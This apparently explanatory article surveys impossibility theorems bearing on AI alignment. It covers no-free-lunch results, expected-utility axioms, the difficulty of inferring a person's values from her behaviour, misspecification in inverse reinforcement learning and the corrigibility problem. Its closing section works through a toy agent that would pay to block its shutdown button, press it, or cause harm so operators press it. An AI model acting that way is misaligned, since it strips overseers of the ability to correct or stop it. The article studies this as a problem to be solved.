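# Impossibility theorems in AI alignment and what they rule out

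## What an impossibility theorem says and how to read one

An impossibility theorem is a mathematical proof that nothing of a given kind has every property on a stated list. For example, Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no construction with straightedge and compass trisects every angle, and Alan Turing proved a century later that no computer program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, researchers have proved or borrowed impossibility theorems about several properties a designer might want in a machine, such as learning a person's values only by watching her, letting its operators switch it off, trusting its own reasoning, and combining many people's preferences fairly.

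### The common form

An impossibility theorem proves that no object in a given class, such as learning algorithms, agents or voting rules, satisfies every condition on a list. Every object in the class therefore violates at least one condition. Physicists use the term "no-go theorem", which *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines in much the same way, as a formal argument that certain assumptions conflict with a theory's predictions, so at least one assumption must be rejected.

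The proof doesn't determine which condition to give up. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, concludes from this that two scientists can accept the same proof and draw different lessons from it, because each will give up the condition she trusts least. Dardashti advises treating a new no-go theorem, at first, as a "go theorem" that shows the ways someone might still reach the goal. Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, compare the conditions to the dials of a combination lock. They read Arrow's theorem, about rules for combining many people's rankings into one, as showing only that one setting of the dials fails to open the lock.

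This advice has a limit, since there are some conditions nobody wants to relax. Freeborn and colleagues themselves contrast Arrow's theorem with Bell's theorem in quantum physics, whose assumptions most physicists treat as fixed. If the only condition left to drop is the property someone wanted, the theorem does rule out the goal.

### Four questions to ask

Two impossibility theorems with the same form can differ greatly in which condition the result mainly depends on, whether the claim covers all cases or only the worst one, and whether it rules out success or only a guarantee of success. They can also differ in which condition can be dropped and what is lost by dropping it.

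An impossibility theorem sometimes depends on a condition missing from its list of assumptions. The computer scientist Richard Lipton, in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?* (2009), recalls an early twentieth-century proof that no chemical rocket could reach orbit. The physics was correct and the estimate of the fuel's energy was reasonable, but the author had assumed without saying so that the rocket's mass stays constant, whereas a rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel. Lipton had lost the reference, so the story is better as an illustration than as history. Dardashti documents a firmer case. In 1967 the physicists Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time can combine with the other symmetries of particles only in a trivial way, and most work on the problem stopped. Within a few years three groups, none of which was trying to get round the theorem,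 had combined them non-trivially, in what physicists now call supersymmetry. Coleman and Mandula had listed five conditions, but their proof also depended on an unstated sixth, that symmetries are represented by a Lie algebra. The three groups had used a more general structure without remarking on it.

Turing's theorem shows why the range of cases matters. Any program that purports to detect halting fails on some input, but the theorem does not rule out success on most inputs. A program whose loops all have fixed bounds must halt, for example, and Lipton mentions a Microsoft project, Terminator, that had good success at detecting whether a program could hang the operating system. A mathematician replying to Lipton's post objected that people who study tilings regularly run into undecidable problems, and that it would be a mistake to think only freakish cases are hard. How much the worst case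 matters also depends on who chooses the inputs. In cryptography an adversary chooses them, so designers have to plan for the worst case.

A theorem may also rule out certainty but still allow a very high probability of success. A well-known 1985 result shows that when computers must agree on something by exchanging messages with no common timing, no protocol can guarantee agreement if even one of them may crash. Lipton points out that engineers need not accept the result's assumptions, since they can use a protocol that makes random choices or one that fails with very low probability. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a failure would do.

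The drawbacks of getting around an impossibility theorem range from none to more than anyone would accept. Putting two marks on the straightedge makes it possible to trisect any angle. By contrast, in 1965 the physicist Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh loosened the conditions of an earlier theorem on combining symmetries. Some non-trivial combinations became mathematically possible, but one kind required translations in more than four dimensions and another interfered with the mathematics that physicists need to represent measurable quantities.

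### The no-free-lunch theorem with eight functions

The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning concern prediction from examples, and a small case is easy to check by hand. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a version by counting alone.

Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three inputs. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such functions, which can be written as their three outputs in order: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. One of them is the true function, and a learner has to predict its values. The learner sees that the first two inputs both give 1. Only 110 and 111 fit that data, and they differ on the third input, so the data alone give the learner no reason to guess 0 rather than 1 for it.

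In general, with n inputs, k possible outputs and m inputs already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. For each possible value at an unseen input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions take that value. Here n = 3, k = 2 and m = 2, so two functions fit the data, one for each value.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, consider a series of predictions instead of a single one. Each morning, someone guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the previous mornings. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Every rule is perfect in one history, wrong each time in one, wrong once in three and wrong twice in three. This is because a rule and a pattern of right and wrong guesses together determine the history, so each of the eight patterns occurs in exactly one history. Guessing that tomorrow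 will be like today therefore gives the same tally as guessing the opposite.

David Wolpert, who proved early versions of the theorem, took it to mean that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". This average gives every history the same weight, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert never justified the equal weights. Earlier critics had observed that equal weighting already assumes a universe in which learning is impossible. Without that assumption, one can still make the weaker claim that any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This worst-case claim rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often learners succeed, and living things and machines do learn.

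The theorem depends on the absence of any prior view about which function is true. A prior assigns a probability to each function before any data come in. If all eight functions get 1/8, the learner is still at fifty-fifty after the two observations. If instead the two constant functions, 000 and 111, get 1/4 each and the other six get 1/12 each, then after the same observations 111 is three times as likely as 110. The impossibility no longer holds under this prior, because the learner should expect a 1 with probability 3/4.

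*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) notes that even some non-uniform priors have symmetries that preserve the result. For example, if every function that starts with a 1 is twice as probable as every function that starts with a 0, then 110 and 111 still have equal weight, so after 11 the third value is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

This escape requires a source for the prior. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same counting applies when a learner tries to get the prior from experience with earlier problems. Suppose a learner faces ten problems and knows the whole function in each of the first nine. The tenth may still be any of the eight functions, and the nine earlier answers favour none of them. Their toy model of evolution gives the same result. Creatures are born with a fixed function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs, and each day those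 that give the wrong output die. If the first generation contains every function in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

Researchers disagree about where to look for the missing assumption. Lattimore and Hutter use a prior that favours functions a short computer program can compute. They prove that under this prior some algorithm beats chance once the problem is large enough, though they call this result "extremely weak". A program's length also depends on the language it is written in, so the choice of language introduces another bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is a mistake to seek a universal prior. Many standard algorithms take both the data and a model that the user picks, and one can reasonably ask only that the algorithm do as well as possible given that model. On both views, the learner depends on an assumption that cannot come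 from the data.

### Five mechanisms

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts impossibility theorems that bear on AI into five groups by mechanism: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, tradeoffs and intractability. In deduction, logic alone yields a contradiction, as in Turing's proof. Indistinguishability arises when two situations call for different answers but look the same to whoever must answer. In induction, the evidence doesn't settle what lies beyond it, as with the eight functions. A tradeoff means that more of one good thing leaves less of another. Intractability means that an answer exists, but computing it takes more time or memory than anyone has. The survey covers theorems ranging from Arrow's theorem to Löb's theorem, which limits what a proof system can prove about its own reliability.

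Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some impossibility theorems have limited application because they are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions. They also concluded that the deductive impossibilities rule out 100 per cent guarantees. That is bad news for someone who wants certainty that a system is secure, but it may change little for someone who would accept a low probability of failure.

### Preferences, utility and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

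Theorems about agents often use the same few terms. A policy is a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each situation. For example, a thermostat's policy might be to heat below 19 degrees and otherwise do nothing. A reward function assigns each action in each situation a number meant to express how good it is. A cleaning robot might get +1 for picking up a crumb and −10 for knocking over a vase.

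A preference relation compares options. An agent weakly prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam if it regards Bangkok as at least as good. If it also weakly prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok, it is indifferent between them; if not, it strictly prefers Bangkok. A utility function assigns numbers to the options so that a strictly preferred option always gets a higher number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a person who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1.

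When outcomes are uncertain, an agent needs more than a ranking of them to choose between actions. A lottery assigns a probability to each of several outcomes, and its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities. If Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam 0, a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam has expected utility 3/4. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions, usually called axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

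- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A traveller who can rank every pair of holidays satisfies it.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Cardiff to Bangkok, then it weakly prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, leaves the preference between them as it was. Someone who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam also prefers a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home to a coin toss between Amsterdam and staying at home.
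- Continuity: if Bangkok lies between the other two, some lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok.

The proof builds the utility function out of the axioms. The best outcome here is Cardiff and the worst is Amsterdam. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between each outcome in between and some matching lottery over those two, and the chance of Cardiff in that lottery is the outcome's utility. If Bangkok's utility is 3/4, an even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff can be reduced to a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam. By independence, the agent is indifferent to replacing Bangkok with its matching lottery, which makes the total chance of Cardiff ½ × ¾ + ½ × 1 = 7/8. This is also the original lottery's expected utility. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

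The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so 0, 3/4 and 1 describe the same preferences as 1, 4 and 5. This means they can't be used to compare how much two people want something. The theorem also doesn't restrict what an agent wants, so a selfish agent and a generous one can both satisfy the axioms. Neither needs to have a utility function in mind.

The result can be restated as an impossibility theorem: no agent satisfies all four axioms and has preferences that expected utility cannot represent. A designer who wants an agent with such preferences must therefore break an axiom, and the consequences depend on which one. An agent that violates transitivity can have circular preferences. If it would trade Amsterdam for Bangkok, Bangkok for Cardiff, and then Cardiff plus a small fee for Amsterdam, it ends up where it started with less money. Completeness has weaker support.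 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers deny that rationality requires it, and one doubtful case is whether an agent should be able to compare teaching two more people to read with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, however, completeness holds automatically, because an agent that faces a choice will end up doing one thing or the other.

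## Inferring a person's values from behaviour

Researchers usually get around the no-free-lunch theorems by using a prior that favours simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that such a prior fails when a machine uses it to infer what a person wants from her behaviour. Their case combines a proof with a conjecture, and the main dispute is over the conjecture.

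### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an observed policy and searches for a reward function that would explain it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) distinguishes two uses for the inferred reward function. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a skilled driver needs only a reward function that produces good driving, whether or not it matches the driver's aims. An assistant that serves someone needs a reward function that matches what she wants, because the assistant will have to act in situations where she has never acted.

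An algorithm that infers a person's values from her behaviour needs some account of how she chooses. This account is called a planner, a function from reward functions to policies that represents how well or badly she pursues her goals. A chess champion and a beginner may both want to win, in which case they have the same reward function but very different planners. A father who lets his daughter beat him may play the same moves as the beginner, but he has a good planner and a different reward function.

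Most algorithms fix the planner in advance. The simplest planner always takes the best action. Another, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes: a person takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward she can expect after the action and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose cake is worth 1 more than salad to a diner. She picks cake half the time if β is 0, 73 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 95 per cent of the time if β is 3. An algorithm can run this calculation backwards. Given a β of 1 and a diner who picks cake 73 per cent of the time, it can infer that cake is worth 1 more than salad to her.

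The Boltzmann model treats people's errors as random, but people also make systematic ones. They forget things, plan too few steps ahead and hold false beliefs. If a diner with a nut allergy keeps ordering a cake without knowing that it contains nuts, the model implies that she values the nutty cake highly. An algorithm could avoid this mistake if it learned the planner along with the reward function, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether observing behaviour is enough to learn both.

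### Any reward function fits any behaviour

In their set-up, the algorithm knows the environment and the person's complete policy, which specifies what she would do in every situation. Further observation could add nothing. The algorithm only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. A pair is compatible with the policy if the planner, applied to that reward function, outputs that policy.

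Theorem 1 states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that outputs the policy whatever reward function it is given. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, behaviour doesn't determine the scale of a reward or utility function, but this is harmless. Other ambiguities disappear once an observer has seen the person in enough different environments. More observation can't resolve the ambiguity in Theorem 1, because the algorithm is already given the person's policy for every situation.

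The theorem doesn't show how much value could be lost through an assistant's ignorance. Regret measures this as how much less value a policy achieves than the best available policy under a given reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

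The bound holds because reversing the signs of all the rewards makes the best policy the worst and the worst the best. Suppose D is the widest gap between the best and worst policies under any of the reward functions. The assistant's policy lies somewhere in that gap. Its regret is its distance from the top under the original rewards, and its distance from the bottom under the reversed ones. The two distances add up to D, so one of them is at least D/2. For example, if cake is worth 1 and salad −1, D is 2. An assistant that always serves cake has a regret of 2 if the diner prefers salad. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever dish the diner likes, and no policy has a lower worst case.

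### Five readings of the same lunch

Suppose a diner with a nut allergy chooses cake over salad on two days. On the second day, the cake contains nuts but the label is missing. The table lists five planner-reward pairs that fit her behaviour equally well, along with what an assistant would serve if it maximised the reward function in each.

| Planner | Reward function | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|---|
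| Maximiser: takes the dish with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she takes, 0 for the rest | Cake | Cake with nuts |
| Minimiser: takes the dish with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she takes, 0 for the rest | Salad | Salad |
| Indifferent: takes the same dish whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Anything | Anything |
| Reasonable: takes the dish she believes is best | Likes cake, and cares much more about avoiding an allergic reaction | Cake | Salad |
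| Reasonable pair with both signs reversed: takes the dish she believes is worst | Dislikes cake, and cares much more about having an allergic reaction | Salad | Cake with nuts |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. The maximiser's reward function is a copy of her policy, so on this reading she never makes a mistake. On the first day this reading looks like common sense, since she takes cake because she likes cake. It differs from the reasonable pair only on the second day. The reasonable pair is the only one of the five that most people would want an assistant to use.

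### What the simplicity argument proves

A natural way to narrow down the compatible pairs is to choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair.

1. Every compatible pair contains the policy. A program that outputs the pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to output the policy.
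2. The policy gives each degenerate pair almost for free. For the indifferent planner, a short program wraps the policy in a function that ignores its input, and adds a reward function that is always zero. For the maximiser, the reward function runs the policy and returns 1 if the action matches, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. The minimiser needs two extra minus signs.
3. A short program can therefore turn the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is, into any of the degenerate ones. None of them can be longer than the simplest pair by more than a small constant.

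As a hypothetical example, if the simplest pair takes 1,000,000 bits and the extra instructions take 200, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

A second result concerns the last row of the table. Reversing a planner's sign makes it treat each reward function as the original planner would treat the opposite one. If the reward function's sign is reversed too, the two changes cancel and the policy stays the same. Two minus signs take few bits, so any compatible pair and its reversal are about equally complex. This includes the reasonable pair, whose reversal describes her as wanting the opposite of everything she really wants.

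Both results depend on the programming language. They would be false in a language where the single symbol "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, one where the extra instructions are short. They admit that a reasonable language has no settled definition, but the instructions take a few lines in any ordinary language.

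The results also leave open whether the reasonable pair is the simplest. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a pair that needs ten more bits than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. If the reasonable pair were the simplest by even ten bits, an algorithm that followed the prior would heavily favour it over any single rival. To show that simplicity leads the algorithm to the wrong pair, one must therefore also show that the reasonable pair is not the simplest.

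Adding other measures of simplicity doesn't change much. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a prior penalising running time does not exclude the indifferent pair, and does not exclude the other two if the planner can read the reward function's program. Without that access, the penalty might exclude the maximiser pair, which runs slowly because its planner has to run the whole policy once for every available action. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the maximiser pair in the other half would meet this requirement.

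### What Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture

In Conjecture 9, Armstrong and Mindermann propose that the reasonable pair's complexity is well above the minimum. They give three arguments rather than a proof, since a formal definition of "reasonable" would already come close to solving the problem.

The first is that human error is complicated. In one experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The reasonable pair has to specify how strong this bias is for each person and product, not just that it exists. It also has to explain why the bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

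The second argument is that judgements about error vary, so any particular pair contains choices that the policy doesn't determine. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagreed about the rational answer in the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can also affect what people report about their own values.

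People have tried for thousands of years to define rationality, but nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring what people want from how they behave. Economists came closest with revealed preference, which treats whatever people choose as what they prefer, but someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this record as suggestive evidence, not proof.

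### The comparison with physics

The main objection to the conjecture is that the same reasoning would defeat Occam's razor in physics, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless there. Physicists also split what they observe, into laws of nature and initial conditions that together generate the history of the universe. In one degenerate split, the initial conditions are empty and the only law is that this whole history happens. In another, the initial conditions are the whole history and the laws do nothing. Both take at most slightly longer to describe than the simplest combination. The three arguments for Conjecture 9 also apply: the true laws and conditions are complicated, they contain information that the history doesn't, and physicists have searched for them for a long time without finishing.

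The objection is right that showing the reasonable pair is complex doesn't show that anything simpler generates the same policy. Perhaps the shortest way to generate a person's policy is to describe her goals and how she pursues them. In that case, every degenerate pair would have to include this description to include the policy, and its additional parts would make it slightly longer than the reasonable pair. This possibility is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

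Armstrong accepted that the proved step has much stronger support than the conjecture, but rejected the comparison with physics. Physicists want to predict events, and the equivalent here is predicting the person's behaviour, which the set-up already assumes the algorithm can do. Separating her wants from her mistakes is a further task that unlimited data and computing power would not complete. The reply was that physicists also need their split, to answer questions about what would have happened. For example, if the only law is that this history happens, it follows that publishing the nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing.

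Armstrong also argued that the reasonable pair contains more information than the policy. The pair generates the policy and, in almost every situation, an assessment of how far the person falls short of her own goals. On the degenerate readings, she either never falls short or always does. Unless some simple calculation can derive the reasonable pair's complicated assessments from the policy, a program that produces both must be longer than one that produces the policy alone. Armstrong granted that such a calculation might exist, though nobody has found one. This argument assumes part of what is in dispute, because if the shortest program for the policy already computes it from the person's goals, that program contains the assessments without being any longer.

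Another reply seems stronger. An observer can test a proposed physical law on billions of transitions in the history of the universe, with each moment as an input and the next as the output. But the observer sees a person's planner work on only one reward function, that person's own, and so can't check what a proposed planner would do with different goals. It's also possible that no reward function drives human behaviour, in which case the simplest program for a person's policy wouldn't divide into a planner and a reward function. So the objection weakens the arguments for Conjecture 9 without showing that simplicity is enough.

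### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs normative assumptions to infer a person's values. These are assumptions about what the person values, or what counts as a mistake, that cannot be learned by observing behaviour. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree with each other. Theorem 1 applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions.

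Simplicity is only one possible constraint, and its failure is little evidence that others would fail. One suggestion is to score each pair on four criteria. The pair should predict what the person does and avoids. The reward function on its own should give high numbers to what she does and low numbers to what she avoids, such as stabbing herself. The pair is also penalised for a complex planner and, more heavily, for a complex reward function. Each degenerate pair does badly on at least one criterion. The minimiser's reward function gives low numbers to everything she does, the indifferent pair's gives no information, and the maximiser's is as complex as her whole policy. The weights would still have to be chosen carefully, because a heavy penalty on complex reward functions favours the one that is always zero. The suggestion also depends on adding a normative assumption, that people mostly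 do what they want.

Speech is also behaviour, so an algorithm that uses what people say about themselves to infer their values needs an assumption about when those remarks are true. For example, someone might say that she would be out exercising if she were more rational. The algorithm can conclude from this that she is making a mistake only if it assumes the remark is true.

Another kind of evidence is the person's internal reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens, and she decides to call. She may want to win money, or she may want to win Bob's affection and hope to flatter him by letting him take a large pot. In this hand, the reward functions for these two goals are exact opposites. If she estimates her chances from the cards and calls because she expects to win, she wants money.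 If she estimates them from Bob's confident manner and calls because she expects to lose, she wants his affection. Her action is the same in both cases, so an observer can use her reasoning to distinguish them only by knowing which internal quantities represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

Armstrong later built a research agenda on this idea. Its basic unit is a partial preference, a comparison of two situations in someone's mental model that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. A researcher would first find these preferences and their strengths, mainly from how a person would answer brief hypothetical questions that don't put her in an unusual state of mind. To interpret them, the researcher would work out which features of the world her internal variables track. The researcher would then extend each preference to situations she has never considered,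 put them all on a common scale and add them up. Her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights in that sum. This would produce a utility function for one person at one time.

Theorem 1 doesn't apply to this procedure, because the procedure uses evidence about mental states as well as behaviour. Its normative assumption is that these comparisons in mental models are what the person wants, which Armstrong presents as a choice of definition, not a discovery. Critics doubted that the extension step could work. For example, someone may value happy experiences without any idea which physical systems have experiences. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet settle such questions, and put the chance that this route would lead to safe AI at a little over 10 per cent.

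In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an approach of this kind as a promising first try. It relies on two assumptions. The first is that the true planner is close to Boltzmann rationality, so the algorithm starts there and adjusts a flexible planner until it fits systematic errors. This assumption excludes the minimiser. The second is that the algorithm can learn the planner from examples in which someone has already supplied the reward function, which leaves the problem to whoever supplies those functions.

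Even if an assistant correctly separates a person's reward function from how she plans, it can achieve more of that reward by making decisions for her when she is not fully rational. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their formalism does not yet represent a person's interest in making her own decisions.

### What a known planner reveals

When an algorithm is given a person's planner, meaning how they turn their values into actions, the person's mistakes can make those values easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this in *Human irrationality* with simulated people, because finding a real person's true reward function would itself require assumptions about irrationality. They modelled eight kinds of irrationality, including Boltzmann noise, short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. They generated 20 random environments, each with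 ten situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. An algorithm given the simulated person's exact planner calculated the probability of each reward function from 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour.

With 30 steps, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality had at least one setting at which the algorithm identified the reward function better than it could from a perfectly rational person's behaviour. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. Chan and colleagues compared rationality with the best setting of each kind, and many settings made inference worse, so the result doesn't mean that irrationality usually helps. They found a similar pattern in a more structured grid environment and in a driving simulation.

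Irrationality can make a person's values easier to infer, because a perfectly rational person often does the same thing under many different reward functions. A rational diner who prefers cake to salad always takes the cake, whether her preference is slight or strong. A Boltzmann-rational diner sometimes takes the salad, but less often the more strongly she prefers cake, so an observer can infer the strength of her preference from how often she chooses each.

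These results depend heavily on the added assumption that the algorithm knows the planner. When the algorithm treated systematically biased people as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. When it assumed the right kind of bias, it did better than with the noisy model, even if the assumed strength was only roughly right.

People may also still be learning what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches such a person and guesses her reward function after each choice. The weaker of their two assumptions about how she learns is that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find out which option is best for her by guessing that it is the one she chose last.

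The observer can't learn the rest of her reward function. Suppose she takes cake every day. She has no regret whether cake is the only dish she likes or she likes every dish equally, a difference that matters when the cake runs out. No method of guessing is right in both cases, so in one of them the observer's total error grows in proportion to the number of days.

The stronger assumption is that her choices are Boltzmann-rational given her current estimates, and that those estimates approach the truth. The observer can then recover all the rewards, up to a constant, from how often she takes each option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if she learns at a typical rate, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero. The guarantee applies only once she has tried every option, and it is weaker if she takes some rarely. The observer also has to know β, and the researchers acknowledge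 that Boltzmann rationality doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning.

### Small errors in the model of the person

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters how much a slightly wrong model distorts the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate ask when an algorithm with unlimited data but the wrong model of human choice still finds a good enough reward function. Their lenient standard requires the inferred and true reward functions to have the same best policies, and their strict standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

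The assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no error on either standard. Boltzmann rationality meets the lenient standard if the person takes every action at least sometimes and the best ones most often, but on the strict standard it tolerates only a wrong β. For the diner who takes cake 73 per cent of the time, cake is worth 1 more than salad if β is 1 and 2 more if β is 0.5, so a wrong β doesn't change which one she is inferred to prefer. A third common model, maximum causal entropy, adds a bonus for varied behaviour to the reward, and on the strict standard it tolerates only an error in the size of that bonus.

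None of these models tolerates errors about how actions change the environment or about the discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. These results counted any difference in the ranking as a failure, though Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that a small error would lead to a similar ranking.

A small error in the assumptions used to infer a person's values can lead to a large error in the result. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. No guarantee can keep the distance between the inferred and true reward functions below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large, however small the error in the assumed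 discount rate. The same holds for errors in assumptions about the environment.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A woman chooses between a café and a park, and the café is worth 1 more to her. She values a reward one step later at 0.91 times its immediate value, but the algorithm inferring her values uses 0.9. A candidate reward function could also include a bonus of 900 for entering the café and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a rate of 0.9, the penalty counts as 900 and cancels the bonus, so the algorithm cannot determine whether the two terms belong in her reward function. At her true rate, the penalty counts as 910. If the algorithm has included both terms, the café comes out 9 worse than the park, and an assistant would steer her away from the café even though she prefers it. With a smaller error in the rate, a larger bonus and penalty would have the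 same effect.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter just as much. Skalse and Abate prove that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards, almost opposite reward functions can produce policies as similar as one likes. A Boltzmann-rational diner with a β of 1 takes cake 50.025 per cent of the time if she prefers it by 0.001 and 49.975 per cent of the time if she prefers salad by 0.001, so a tiny measurement error can reverse the inferred preference. In this case the mistake does her almost no harm because her preference is so slight, but the distance measure ignores scale and counts a slight preference as much as a strong one.

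These are worst-case results, and the café example depends on an implausibly large bonus and penalty. Skalse and Abate mention that a designer might avoid the problem by excluding such reward functions in advance, but this adds the assumption that the true reward function is among those that remain. They also suggest combining behaviour with other sources of data, and advise developers to examine a learned reward function carefully before relying on it.

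### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an AI system's past behaviour predicts what it will do in a new environment if the observer already knows what it wants. They assume that the system acts on a model of cause and effect, that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment, that the system maximises expected utility, and that the observer can see the utility it receives.

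Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, the first treatment makes 40 per cent of patients healthy and the second 60 per cent. An observer knows these rates and how often each outcome occurs at each of two levels of blood pressure. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two causal models agree on everything seen in training but differ on these new patients. In one model, the first treatment makes 20 per cent of them healthy and the second 80 per cent. In the other, the first makes 80 per cent healthy and the second 40 per cent. The observer doesn't know which model the system has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

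The training data still narrow the range of possible values for the advantage that the system sees in the second treatment. Without data, this advantage could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, where 1 means that everyone becomes healthy with the second treatment and nobody does with the first. The data limit it to between −0.4 and 0.8, or to between −0.55 and 0.88 if the system's beliefs about the training environment may be slightly wrong. In other cases the range lies entirely on one side of zero, so the observer can be sure that the system will not choose the worse treatment. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when behaviour rules out a decision in this way.

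If the system learns only that some part of its environment has changed, and not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. An observer also cannot tell from behaviour whether the system believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have fared equally well as a member of a different group. No record of behaviour can rule out that the system believes its decisions are perfectly fair, or show that it believes they are even close to fair.

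## Shutdown buttons and agents that maximise expected utility

An assistant that has inferred the wrong values will act on them until someone stops it, and its past behaviour may give no warning. Its operators therefore need an off switch that it won't interfere with. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked whether an expected-utility maximiser can have one. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it, even though its goals would normally give it a reason to resist. As a small test case they took an agent with a shutdown button, and they set five requirements for its utility function:

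1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises its normal utility function, which is the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want.

### Why a maximiser interferes with its button

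Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to continuing to run and 2 to being shut down, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 6. If it can block the button by giving up 1 unit of utility, its expected utility is 9, so it blocks the button. It would give up as much as 4 units to do so. With the two values reversed, it would give up just as much to press the button itself. If it couldn't reach the button, it might do something harmful so that the programmers would press it.

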